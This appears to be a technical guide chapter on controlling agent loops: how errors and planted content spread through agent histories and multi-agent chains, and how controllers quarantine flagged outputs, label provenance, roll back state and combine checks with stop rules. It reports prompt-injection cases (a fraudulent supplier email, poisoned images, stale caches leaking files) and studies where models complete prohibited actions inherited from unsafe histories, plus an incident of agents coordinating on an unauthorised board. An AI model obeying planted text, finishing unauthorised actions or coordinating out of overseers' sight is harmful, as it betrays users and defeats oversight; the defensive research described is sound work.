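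Small error rates matter in long tasks. If a model gets each turn right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *t* turns without a mistake with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% accuracy per turn, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 turns without a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, accuracy per turn also fell as the runs got longer. They counted a turn as correct if the model changed the total by the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so the fall doesn't come from counting earlier mistakes again.

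To test whether the length of the history or the errors in it caused the decline, the researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models had become less accurate by then even with an error-free history, so length mattered. But at the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

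Larger models performed better on long tasks but were still subject to self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but got worse as the researchers added errors to it. This is probably because training teaches models to continue a text in the most plausible way, and a text with many wrong sums most plausibly continues with another.

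Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These are rough estimates, because nobody reran the tasks with the errors removed.

Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. Asking the model to recheck the whole sum in every turn was less successful. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but it also filled their context windows sooner and made the later collapse sharper.

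### Do reasoning models escape?

In the running-sum task, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on task success may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a pattern, or that leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the context may have helped.

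*Contextual Drag* (2026), a later study, suggests that models in general are unlikely to escape the influence of earlier errors. It reports tests of 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. When the context contained a failed attempt, the models' new solutions resembled it and repeated similar errors. Leading models were affected less than small open ones. GPT-OSS-20B got worse from round to round in a loop where it was shown its previous attempt each time. Labelling the draft as incorrect did not remove the effect.

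The difference probably comes from how much the model needs its earlier output. In the running-sum task, it can recalculate the total from the words and ignore its previous answers. In a refinement loop, it works from the previous draft, including its errors.

Errors also cluster within a single stretch of reasoning. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% for steps that follow a correct step and 8.9% for steps that follow an error. Some of that gap may come from hard passages that cause several errors in a row. *FoE* (2026) gives a more direct explanation, which is that models keep reusing a wrong value or assumption. Correcting a later error that came from the original mistake leaves that mistake in the context, where it produces new errors. Many apparent corrections also change only the wording. A critic that finds a wrong total should therefore look for the step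 where the wrong number first appeared.

### When the record of an error is useful

Keeping an error in the history can also help a model avoid repeating it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call that has just failed. Deleting the failed attempt and retrying made exact repeats 2.6 times as common and didn't raise task success. The deletion restored the context that had produced the bad call, and a model that always chooses its most likely output will produce the same call from the same context. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong eliminated exact repeats in models that choose their outputs this way.

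Deletion is even riskier if the error changed something outside the conversation. If an agent overwrites the wrong file, removing the message doesn't restore the file, and the agent still needs a record of what it did. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) treats the record and the damage as separate problems, and finds that cleaning the record hurts when the damage remains.

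Agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks may favour both recovery and completion, so the figures don't prove that recovery caused the success. They suggest, though, that a controller shouldn't relax its checks because an agent has fixed one of several mistakes.

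### Contamination along a chain of four agents

When agents work in sequence, each can pass on bad output from the one before it. Wang built a chain of planner, executor, specialist and validator agents, and planted false or manipulated content in the planner only. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, but had separate instructions and contexts. With no checks between them, the planner's output was contaminated in 40% of runs, the executor's in 47%, the specialist's in 72% and the validator's in 75%.

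Wang then added checks at every boundary between agents, with 100 runs in each condition:

| Check at each boundary | Final output contaminated | At least one agent contaminated | All four contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 78% | 39% |
| Comparison with clean references | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Adaptive detection of unusual behaviour | 4% | 60% | 0% |

The checks stopped contamination from reaching the end of the chain, but in most runs at least one agent still picked it up. That matters if agents can act before the final output, for example by sending an email.

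The 0% result is a best case because the check compared each output with a reference that Wang had generated before planting anything, and a working system seldom has such a reference. The 100 runs also cover only five scenarios, each run 20 times with different wording and distractions, so the rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

In the runs without checks, at least one agent showed contamination in 78 cases, but the planner showed it in only 40 of them. In the other 38, contamination first became visible further down the chain, so a check on the planner's output alone could have missed it.

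A more practical check uses a fresh model call that can't see the contaminated context. In a separate test of single agents, Wang found that this cut contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. Asking a model to check itself in the same context was unreliable. It made no difference to GPT-4o-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4's contamination rate rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of only two runs in 20.

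### How long planted content lasts

Some kinds of content fade during a conversation and others don't. Wang planted four kinds, continued with unrelated messages and then tested whether the model still followed them. The table shows the number of runs in which it did:

| Planted content | Llama 3.1 8B, turn 10 | Two small Qwen coding models, turn 20 | GPT-4o-mini, turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 each | 0 of 5 |
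| Preference, such as always recommending Python | 10 of 10 | 5 of 5 each | 5 of 5 |
| Style or persona | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 each | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 each | 5 of 5 |

Only preferences lasted on every model. A model's training may lead it to reject the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Lyon, but a request to recommend Python doesn't contradict its training. But the Qwen models accepted the false claims, so a controller can't rely on a model to correct even obvious errors.

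The Qwen models didn't repeat the false fact when Wang first planted it, but by turn 20 they had repeated it in every run. A clean reply right after exposure is therefore weak evidence that a model has ignored the content. The table has only five or ten runs per cell, so it shows large differences but not precise rates.

A keyword search counted corrections such as "not Lyon, but Paris" as contamination because they contained the word "Lyon". Wang compared the search with a judge model and found that this mistake gave it a false-positive rate of 83% on replies to false facts. A controller that relied on such a search would remove the corrections along with the errors.

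### Agents that take over unfinished unsafe work

Unsafe content can spread without an attacker. In Wu and colleagues' account, which borrows from epidemiology, one agent departs from its authorised task during ordinary work, other agents adopt its plan, and some of them may later correct themselves. Wu and colleagues call the first departure a mutation, meaning a change in the agent's behaviour within one session, not a change to its weights or to a message as it spreads.

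Suppose each affected agent passes its work to *d* others before it recovers or someone stops it, and each recipient adopts the unsafe plan with probability *q*. One affected agent then affects

*R*₀ = *dq*

others on average. If *R*₀ is below 1, a chain reaches 1/(1 − *R*₀) agents on average, counting the first. With three handoffs and a 40% chance of adoption, both invented numbers, *R*₀ is 1.2 and the chain can keep growing. Halving the handoffs lowers it to 0.6, and the average chain then reaches only 2.5 agents. Making the first departure rarer would mean fewer chains, but each one would spread as far as before.

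Wu and colleagues measured only one part of this process, whether a model will carry out an unsafe plan it inherits. Their 20 scenarios include customer refunds, software releases and patient data. A Qwen model modified to weaken its safeguards wrote each unsafe history, inspecting the task with two harmless tool calls and then proposing a prohibited action. The researchers ran the action in an isolated simulator to check its effect, then cut its result and everything after it from the history so the action appeared to be still pending. They gave this history to another model as if that model had written it, along with the one-word message "Continue".

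For comparison, the same models received an ordinary task and a direct request for the prohibited action. The percentages show how often each model carried that action out:

| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Unfinished unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each model ran each scenario once per condition, so a difference of 5 percentage points represents a single scenario, and Qwen's small increase means little. The other three models were much more likely to finish the harmful work than to start it on request, so a developer who tests only direct requests would underestimate the danger.

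Complete actions that were ready to run spread most readily. When GLM-5.3 Flash received only the first part of a history, it did harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the shortened history ended with a complete tool call. DeepSeek did no harm in 60 such runs, compared with 17 of 20 when the history included the final harmful call. A paused loop can resume in the same state, with a proposed action waiting. Before running the action, the controller should check that the current user has authorised it, rather than infer authorisation from the history.

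The study doesn't give a recovery rate. In a run without harm, the model may have refused, tried and failed, or run out of time. DeepSeek never completed the task safely in its 60 harmless runs. It timed out in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. GLM-5.3 Flash completed the task safely in 14 of its 60 shortened runs, but it had inherited someone else's plan, so this result doesn't measure how often agents recover from their own plans.

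The natural rate of first departures is also unknown. A model that did no harm in 20 ordinary tasks could still do harm in as many as 13.9% of such tasks, at the 95% confidence level. A far lower rate would matter in a large service because it makes so many decisions. If an agent departs from its task once in 10,000 decisions on average, the chance of at least one departure in 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%.

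### What defences cost in cooperation

An agent that distrusts other agents' messages is harder to contaminate but harder to work with. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using an experimental network of agents. An attacker sent one agent malicious instructions that could spread to the rest. Some defences added safety instructions to each agent's prompt. Others, which the researchers call vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of having handled such a message safely. Both types had an active version that told the agent to act against the spread as well as refuse the message.

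The defences reduced how far the malicious instructions spread and how often agents carried them out, but they also tended to make agents refuse unusual, harmless requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* measures cooperation by how often agents accept these requests, which leaves out other drawbacks such as slower work. Accepting them is still an important part of cooperation, because a warning that an earlier result was wrong may also look like an unusual request.

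Defences can also reduce the variety of a group's answers. In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026) simulated agents that exchange images as they talk. An attacker plants an image designed so that agents keep retrieving it and passing it on. Earlier defences spread a "cure" image that agents retrieve instead, which makes the agents' responses more alike.

Ma and colleagues instead had each agent simulate its next conversations in several personas. If all the personas kept choosing the same image and giving similar replies, the agent searched its collection for the cause and deleted it. The highest cumulative infection rate fell from over 95% to below 5.47%, and responses stayed about as varied as those of an uninfected group. The simulated conversations require extra model calls. Attackers can also plant messages to block a group's work, and stopping this requires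 separate defences.

### From simulations to deployed systems

Contamination between agents is also a concern outside the laboratory. During an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate. Wu and colleagues cite an investigation in which the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 participants on the board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safe behaviour in individual agents often does not carry over to groups.

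However, the incident doesn't confirm the epidemic account. The agents may have learned of the board from one another, which would be contagion, but they may also have found it independently or received the same clue in their tasks. Cutting the links between agents would not prevent either of the last two.

In the simulations, the researchers planted the bad content themselves, so the results don't show how often it arises in normal use. Wang's 75% is the rate after planting content in the first agent, and the handoff study's 40% to 95% is the rate after giving a model a complete unsafe plan. Natural errors may be less persuasive than content researchers selected, or harder to spot because they look like ordinary work. Wu and colleagues tested a single handoff, so their experiment can't show whether the recipients would have passed the plan on.

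A developer estimating the risk in a particular system would need to know how often bad outputs arise, which agents read them, how many act on them or pass them on, and how long it takes to stop them. The controller can collect much of this by recording which earlier outputs, summaries and files went into each call. When a check later flags an output, the developer can use the same record to find other outputs that may need to be withdrawn.

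## Quarantining a flagged output

When a safety check flags an output, the controller has to keep that output out of later rounds while preserving the evidence and the rest of the work. Suppose an agent is paying a company's invoices. In round 4 it opens an email, apparently from a supplier, that gives a new bank account. The agent writes a plan to pay that account, and a check flags the plan.

### The procedure

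1. The controller checks each new output before writing it to shared history, memory or a file, and checks each tool call before running it.
2. If the check flags an output, the controller leaves it out of every later call.
3. It stores the original where the agents can't read it, with the reason for the flag, the round, the model and a list of what the model had read.
4. It puts a placeholder where the output stood.
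5. It looks for anything derived from the output, such as summaries, notes, files and messages to other agents.
6. If it finds any, it returns the loop to a saved state from before the contamination.
7. A person or a separate check decides whether to release the output.

When the check comes before the write, the fifth step usually finds nothing. The list of inputs still matters, because the cause of a bad output may already be in the history. In this example, the email is already in the history, and an agent that rereads it may write the same plan again, so the controller should quarantine the email too.

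*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes keeping a short record every time text moves between the context, history, memory and outside world. Each record identifies the inputs and outputs and contains a fingerprint of the previous record, so later edits and deletions can be detected. In the paper's tests, a record averaged 524 bytes and typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond to write. Across 120 runs with planted faults, the records identified the exact step at fault 98.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% without the fields linking outputs to inputs. The planted faults were the kinds the records were designed to catch, so the rate would probably be lower in a working system.

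### Checks that block and checks that run alongside

OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes two ways to time a check on the user's input. A blocking check finishes before the model starts. A parallel check, which is the default, runs at the same time as the model and its tools. If it finds a problem, it halts the run, but by then the model may have used tokens or run a tool. For example, if the check takes 0.5 seconds and a payment tool finishes in 0.3 seconds, the payment goes through before the check can stop it. OpenAI recommends blocking checks when starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more.

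A controller can make a similar trade between rounds by starting round 5 while it checks the output of round 4. If the check flags round 4, the controller has to discard round 5 too. Starting early is safe only if round 5 can't change anything outside the loop.

These checks also cover only part of a multi-agent system. Input checks run only for the first agent and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer, so the agents in between get neither. Tool checks run before and after every call to a tool they are attached to, but only for tools the developer has written as functions. They don't cover OpenAI's hosted tools or its built-in tools for running commands, controlling a computer and editing files. The controller therefore needs its own check wherever one agent's output becomes another's input.

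### When the check itself breaks

A check can time out, crash or call a model that no longer exists. The controller must then either fail closed and block the output, or fail open and let it through.

OpenAI also publishes a separate package of ready-made checks, which fails open by default, according to its *Quickstart*. If a check can't run, the package reports no violation and the work continues. The guide calls this mode "fail-safe", although it protects the service's availability and not its users. A stricter setting raises an error instead. The guide's example of a failure is an invalid model name. If a developer mistyped the name under the default setting, the check would fail every time and the package would report every output as clean.

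Failing closed also has a drawback, because one breakdown in a check can end a whole run. If a check breaks down independently in 1% of rounds, stopping at the first breakdown would end about 18% of 20-round runs. The controller should therefore normally retry the check before it blocks anything.

If 2% of outputs are unsafe and the check breaks down on 1% of outputs, failing open would release only one output in 5,000 that is both unsafe and unchecked. This estimate assumes breakdowns are unrelated to content, but a very long or malformed output may be more likely to crash the check. A sensible compromise is to fail open for a draft that only a person will read, and to fail closed for writes to shared memory and for tool calls with outside effects. For agents doing cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises failing closed whenever the review of an action times out or becomes unavailable.

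### What the next round may see

If the placeholder contains too little, the model may repeat the mistake. If it contains too much, it may pass the mistake on.

| Next round sees | In the invoice example | Risk of repeating the mistake | Risk of passing it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The plan disappears | High | Very low |
| Neutral notice | "An output was withheld." | Fairly high | Very low |
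| Category | "Withheld: unverified payment details." | Moderate | Low |
| Rewritten version | The plan without the account number | Depends on the rewrite | Highest |
| Fixed fields | Action: payment. Status: blocked. Reason: account not on file. Next step: ask a person. | Low | Low if ordinary code fills them in |

The ratings are judgments, since no study has compared all five. *Feedback That Backfires* provides the clearest evidence against showing nothing, as it found that models repeated a failed tool call more often after the call was deleted.

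The best evidence for fixed fields comes from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026). When the agent in that study went wrong, the controller returned it and its simulated environment to an earlier state but kept a memory with four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts, and an analysis of why the last attempt failed. The memory left out the agent's current position and possessions because they would no longer be accurate after the return. On a set of simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the agent succeeded in 76.75% of tasks, compared with 69.37% when it went back without the memory and 70.48% when it kept the memory without going back.

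The advantage didn't hold on GAIA research questions with Qwen3.8-27B, where an older method that keeps only written reflections scored about two points higher. The experiments also involved ordinary mistakes rather than attacks. A model wrote the four parts in free text, where a planted instruction could survive, so for unsafe outputs the controller should choose each part from a fixed list of values.

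Rewriting works best when the harmful part has a recognisable form. Pydantic, which makes tools for building agents, has functions that remove access keys, card numbers, email addresses and similar items but keep the surrounding text, so an agent that quoted a secret key doesn't lose its work. In the invoice example, the problem is the plan itself. If the account number is removed, the agent may go back to the email in the next round to look it up.

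Naming the category of a flagged output helps the model avoid the problem when it retries, but it can also show a model trying to evade the check what to disguise. OpenAI's tool checks can replace a result with a message such as "Output contained sensitive data", which is enough information for a model retrying in good faith. When the controller suspects an attack, a neutral notice that omits the category is safer.

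Leaving the original in place with a warning is no substitute for any of these. *ChronoMem* (2026) tested whether models could answer questions as if they had never seen the later part of a conversation. Models told only to ignore that part scored 0.9% to 2.8% on a measure of overlap with the right answers, which *ChronoMem* describes as near chance. Restoring a copy of the memory saved before that part worked best for all three models. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that agents ignored a passive warning tag on doubtful memories.

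### How Anthropic handles refusals

Several Anthropic models run with safety classifiers, programs that can decline a request or cut off a reply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* and *Handle streaming refusals* describe what the developer's program should do next.

1. Recognise the refusal. It arrives as a successful response with the `stop_reason` label `refusal`, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. The response may name a category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, but the category can be empty, so the program should test the label.
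2. Discard any partial output. The classifier may step in halfway through a reply, and the text up to that point is incomplete.
3. Reset the context by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal, or by clearing the history. If the program simply continues, the refusals continue too.
4. Optionally, retry the request on another model.

The sample code clears the entire history, which is simple but would discard all the earlier work in a long loop. Removing one turn keeps more of that work, but it only helps if that turn caused the flag.

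Anthropic can run the retry on its own servers, using the model it recommends for the category or up to three that the developer names. If the reply arrives all at once, the second model starts over and the partial output disappears. If the reply is streamed, the second model continues from the partial text, and Anthropic tells developers to keep that text in the history. A developer who wants a strict quarantine should therefore avoid streaming with this feature or write the retry by hand. In either mode, the program should drop unfinished tool calls from the model that declined.

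The retry mainly corrects false alarms, and Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can trigger its classifiers. The retry also gives a harmful request a second chance to get through. Anthropic limits that risk by matching each model's safeguards to its capability, and for some categories it recommends no second model.

Sub-agents need their own retry handling, because the retry setting doesn't apply to model calls made inside a tool. Claude can also refuse in ordinary text, without any classifier being involved. A controller that checks only for the `refusal` label would pass that text to the next round as if it were an answer.

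### Stored reasoning that depends on removed text

Claude's replies can include thinking blocks, which hold its reasoning in encrypted form. The controller sends these blocks back with the conversation history so that Claude can build on them. On recent models, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each block is valid only with the exact instructions, tools and messages that came before it. If any of these change, Anthropic's servers reject the request or, if the developer has chosen this option, drop the affected blocks.

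Suppose the controller detects in round 9 that the email from round 4 was fraudulent and replaces it with a placeholder. The reasoning Claude wrote after reading the email, through round 9, no longer matches the history, but its reasoning from rounds 1 to 3 is unaffected.

Anthropic introduced the rule to stop competitors from copying its models. Anthropic's help-centre article, also titled *Preserved thinking*, explains that a user could get Claude to print the hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. The rule covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models.

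A careful quarantine would discard those thinking blocks anyway, because they may repeat the fraudulent account number and the developer can't search encrypted text. Anthropic tells developers who remove secrets or injected text to also remove every thinking block after the point where the removed text first appeared. Claude then works without that reasoning, and dropping blocks can make it write many more tokens. Checking the output before the write avoids losing the reasoning, because no later reasoning then depends on the bad text.

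### Labels that follow derived text

To find what a bad output has influenced, the controller needs a record of where each piece of text came from. An origin label records a text's source and how far to trust it. When a model generates new text, the controller labels it according to the model's input.

The controller should supply the label. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check should have flagged. Attaching the label when a tool returned its result, and tying it to the call the controller had made, prevented these failures.

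Summaries make labelling harder. If a summary covers 15 trusted messages and one doubtful email, the cautious rule is to give the whole summary the email's label. After a few summaries, the loop may have no trusted text left. The controller can limit this by summarising trusted and untrusted messages separately, or by labelling each claim.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured the difference. They wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim, such as a user's home city. In one history the user stated it. In the other it came from a source that had no right to authorise the later action, such as a third-party report. Seven models then received the claim as a stored memory, along with a task that needed it:

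| What the memory contained | Unauthorised actions taken | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim, with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim, worded to include its source | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim, with the lowest label of anything in the history | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim, with its own correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
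| Source wording and its own correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning and the lowest-label rule made the models act less often, whether or not the user had authorised the action. Only labelling individual claims blocked most bad actions while still allowing the good ones.

When a model assigned the labels in a complete system, unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, and completed tasks went from 139 to 140. Some models still ignore labels. GPT-5.4 mini took the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases even when the claim had the correct label, so ordinary code should enforce the label before a tool runs.

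Without labels, information about a claim's authority disappears quickly. Zhan and colleagues tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims ended up looking more authoritative than their source allowed. The remaining combination avoided the error only because it stored none of the unauthorised claims.

### Late detection and the clean state

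If the controller detects the problem in round 9, it can undo rounds 5 to 8 by returning to the state saved at the end of round 3 or by removing only the outputs derived from the email. Selective removal preserves more work but suits few loops. If each round takes the full history as input, every round after the email arrives has it in its input, so all their outputs count as derived. Selective removal is useful when agents read only what they need and the records show which ones read the email.

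It is usually best to return to the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the flagged output. Yu and colleagues use this rule for ordinary failures, because going back further discards good work and not going back far enough leaves the cause in place.

Deleting flagged text from a transcript may not remove its influence on the model. As a model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token, and a server can keep these in a key/value cache to avoid processing the same text twice. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had an agent read text naming an attacker's address, then deleted that text from the transcript but continued with the old cache. The next request did not contain the address, but in 25 of 63 cases, across seven open models, the agent still sent a confidential file to the attacker. In seven of those 25 cases, the text only stated a recipient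 and gave no command. When the researchers rebuilt the cache from the cleaned transcript, the agent sent the file to the right place every time.

Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their cases and three failed in none, and model size didn't predict which ones would fail. The problem arises only when a program deliberately continues an old session's cache. Servers that reuse cached text only where it matches the new request don't have this problem. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine what commercial providers do behind their interfaces. A developer who runs a model privately should discard or restore the cache whenever the history is rolled back.

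Restoring an earlier state can also repeat an action outside the loop. In an example from *ACRFence* (2026), an agent transfers $500 to Bob under a reference number it made up. Bob's receipt service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the controller restores the state from before the transfer. The agent repeats the transfer with a new reference number, so the bank treats it as a second payment. The controller should keep a record of completed actions and their reference numbers outside the saved state, and check it before allowing a similar action.

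### Removing a suspect agent

When several agents debate, the controller can exclude the agent that seems to be producing bad outputs. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) represents a debate as a graph, with a node for each agent in each round and an edge for each message. A language model turns every answer into an embedding. A small neural network then compresses the graph and its embeddings and tries to rebuild them. The controller treats the agent whose answer and connections are rebuilt least accurately as the most unusual, and removes it from later rounds.

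In one example, four agents disagreed on a mathematics problem. The controller removed one agent, which an attacker had taken over. The other three still disagreed, so it removed another, which had invented a fact. The remaining two agreed on the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from each of several benchmarks, three times over. These are the accuracies on mathematics problems, compared with plain debate and with DyLAN, an agent framework that has no special defence:

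| Source of errors | Model | Plain debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' own inventions | GPT-3.5 | 34.6% | 40.8% | 56.2% |
| Models' own inventions | GPT-4o | 52.3% | 76.4% | 78.5% |
| One corrupted agent | GPT-3.5 | 32.3% | 43.6% | 52.2% |
| One corrupted agent | GPT-4o | 45.2% | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Altered messages | GPT-3.5 | 31.1% | 41.3% | 53.9% |
| Altered messages | GPT-4o | 51.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

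With the stronger model, GUARDIAN leads DyLAN by only about two questions in 100. Its detection rate averaged above 80%, and its shrinking group of agents needed fewer model calls than the alternatives. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 55.1% with three agents to 45.5% with seven, although the paper describes performance as consistent across group sizes.

A more basic problem is that GUARDIAN looks for unusual answers, and an unusual answer may be the right one. In Shu's study, at least one model dissented on most of the programs that the first majority misjudged, so removing the outlier in those cases would have removed a correct answer. It is safer to take away a suspect agent's access to tools and shared memory but keep its answer for the final check.

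### A reader without tools

The methods so far work only if a check detects the bad output. Another approach is to treat all outside text as possibly hostile and limit what it can do. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using a privileged model that can call tools and a quarantined model that can't. Only the quarantined model reads untrusted text. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's results under names such as `$VAR1`, which the privileged model uses without seeing the contents. If an email contains an instruction to delete all messages, the model that reads it has no tool for doing so.

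In this design, the quarantined model could extract the attacker's bank account from the email, and the privileged model would pay it without seeing the account number. Willison credits CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, with addressing this flaw. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anything reads the untrusted data. A separate interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from, and applies a policy before every tool call. In the invoice example, the interpreter would mark the account number as coming from an email. If the policy allows payments only to accounts from the company's own register, the interpreter blocks the payment, even if the attacker manipulated both models.

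According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and completed a comparable share of tasks. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises this choice because features such as error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. A plan written in advance also fits poorly with loops in which each step depends on what the model has just read.

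A controller can borrow part of the design for its placeholders. A model without tools reads the quarantined output and picks one of, say, 16 reasons from a list. That choice carries only four bits, too few for an instruction, whereas a 200-character free-text field has room for one. The limit stops commands from getting through, but the chosen reason can still be wrong.

### False alarms and release

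Most flagged outputs may be harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, and a check catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the good ones. It flags about 29 outputs, 20 of which are good. If a loop runs for 20 rounds and every output is good, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. These false alarms are the reason to store flagged outputs instead of deleting them.

The agent that wrote an output shouldn't be able to release it. For sensitive actions in cybersecurity, OpenAI suggests giving a separate reviewer the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it. If the reviewer is a model, the text it reads may contain planted instructions, so it should have no tools and return only "release" or "hold". A person should review payments and other irreversible actions.

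A released output should enter the history as a new message, with a note of who approved it. Restoring it to its old place would change what came before the later reasoning, which can invalidate stored thinking blocks, and would falsely suggest that the intervening rounds had read it. The approval should cover one use. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that agents can repeat a single approved action when they retry or resume after a crash. Preventing this requires a count of uses stored outside the history.

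Some copies will have no label, for example if an agent typed the account number into a spreadsheet or described the plan to a colleague in different words. A search can find the number but probably not the description. Gaps in the records matter because, in one system that Shah and Kathrotia cite, blocking the measured leaks from a shared memory required recording 75% to 90% of the links between entries and their sources.

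Copies that have left the organisation are even harder to quarantine. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that a company has full control only where it governs every agent. Once its agents deal with other companies' agents, it depends on shared rules, and on the open internet there may be none. The controller can ask a recipient to delete a message but can't enforce the request, so messages to outsiders need a blocking check that fails closed.

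## Combining stop rules with quarantine

Stop rules depend on the results of past rounds, and quarantine removes some of those results. A controller that runs the two separately can treat a row of placeholders as a finished answer, or release an unchecked final draft. Doing the steps in the right order prevents most of these errors.

### One controller for both

```
flags = 0
repeat:
    if the budget can't cover a round, its check and a closing message:
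        end("budget")
    reserve that amount
    output = run_round(history)
    charge the actual cost of the round
    verdict = check(output), and charge for the check

    if verdict is not "clean":
        quarantine(output) and put a placeholder in the history
        flags = flags + 1
        if verdict is "severe" or flags > flag_cap:
            end("safety halt")
    else:
        commit(output)
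        update the stop signals from committed outputs only
        if a stop rule fires:
            end(the name of that rule)

end(reason):
    return the reason and, if the reason allows it, the best committed output
```

"Budget" here means any cap on money, rounds, tokens or time. The controller reserves budget before it runs anything because it can't use a draft without enough budget left to check it. Suppose a round costs at most $0.10, its check $0.02, and a closing message with its own check $0.05. The controller then needs $0.17 to start another round, so it ends the loop if only $0.16 is left. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) takes a similar reserve out of the stated budget instead of adding it on top. It lets a running check finish even if the check goes slightly past the time limit, because an interrupted check gives no verdict.

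The controller counts each round against the budget before the output is checked for safety, so flagged rounds use up the budget too. If a cap of ten rounds counted only committed outputs and the check flagged 80% of all outputs, the loop would run for 50 rounds on average. Flagged rounds also cost money. Anthropic bills for refusals in some categories and for any reply that its classifiers cut off partway, and it counts every refused request against the customer's rate limits.

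Only clean outputs enter the history. If one contains a tool call, the controller runs the tool after this step and checks the result as a new output. The sample agent loop in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) updates its state, and may summarise it, before testing whether to stop. A safety check added to the stop test would come too late, because the summary might already contain the unsafe text. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes LoopHarness, a defence that follows an order similar to the controller's. It admits work, runs it, evaluates the outcome, saves only what it accepts, updates a risk score and then decides whether to halt.

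If a later check flags an output that the controller has already committed, the controller should withdraw it and recalculate the stop signals without it. The sketch also leaves out the case where a check breaks down and returns no verdict. The controller should then retry the check once and, if there is still no verdict, quarantine the output and end the loop, since another draft won't fix the check.

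### How placeholders imitate convergence

Take a convergence rule that stops after two successive distances below 0.06. The writer produces one clean draft and then three that the check flags:

| Round | What the history contains | Distance if placeholders count | Distance if the controller skips them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft | none | none |
| 2 | Placeholder | 0.70 | skipped |
| 3 | Placeholder | 0 | skipped |
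| 4 | Placeholder | 0 | skipped |

If placeholders count, the two zeros fill the patience window and the loop reports convergence after round 4, even though the writer has produced three unsafe drafts in a row. If the controller returns the latest text, the user receives a placeholder.

A single placeholder can cause the opposite error, delaying a stop that was due. When a placeholder falls between two nearly identical drafts, it produces two large distances, which reset the patience window.

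The fix is to compare each committed draft with the previous committed draft, so that a flagged round neither counts toward the patience window nor resets it. The loop can still converge misleadingly if the writer alternates between the same safe draft and a revision that the check flags every time, because the identical safe drafts trigger the stop rule. Stopping is sensible in that case, but the controller should report the number of flagged rounds, since the answer settled only after the check had removed every alternative.

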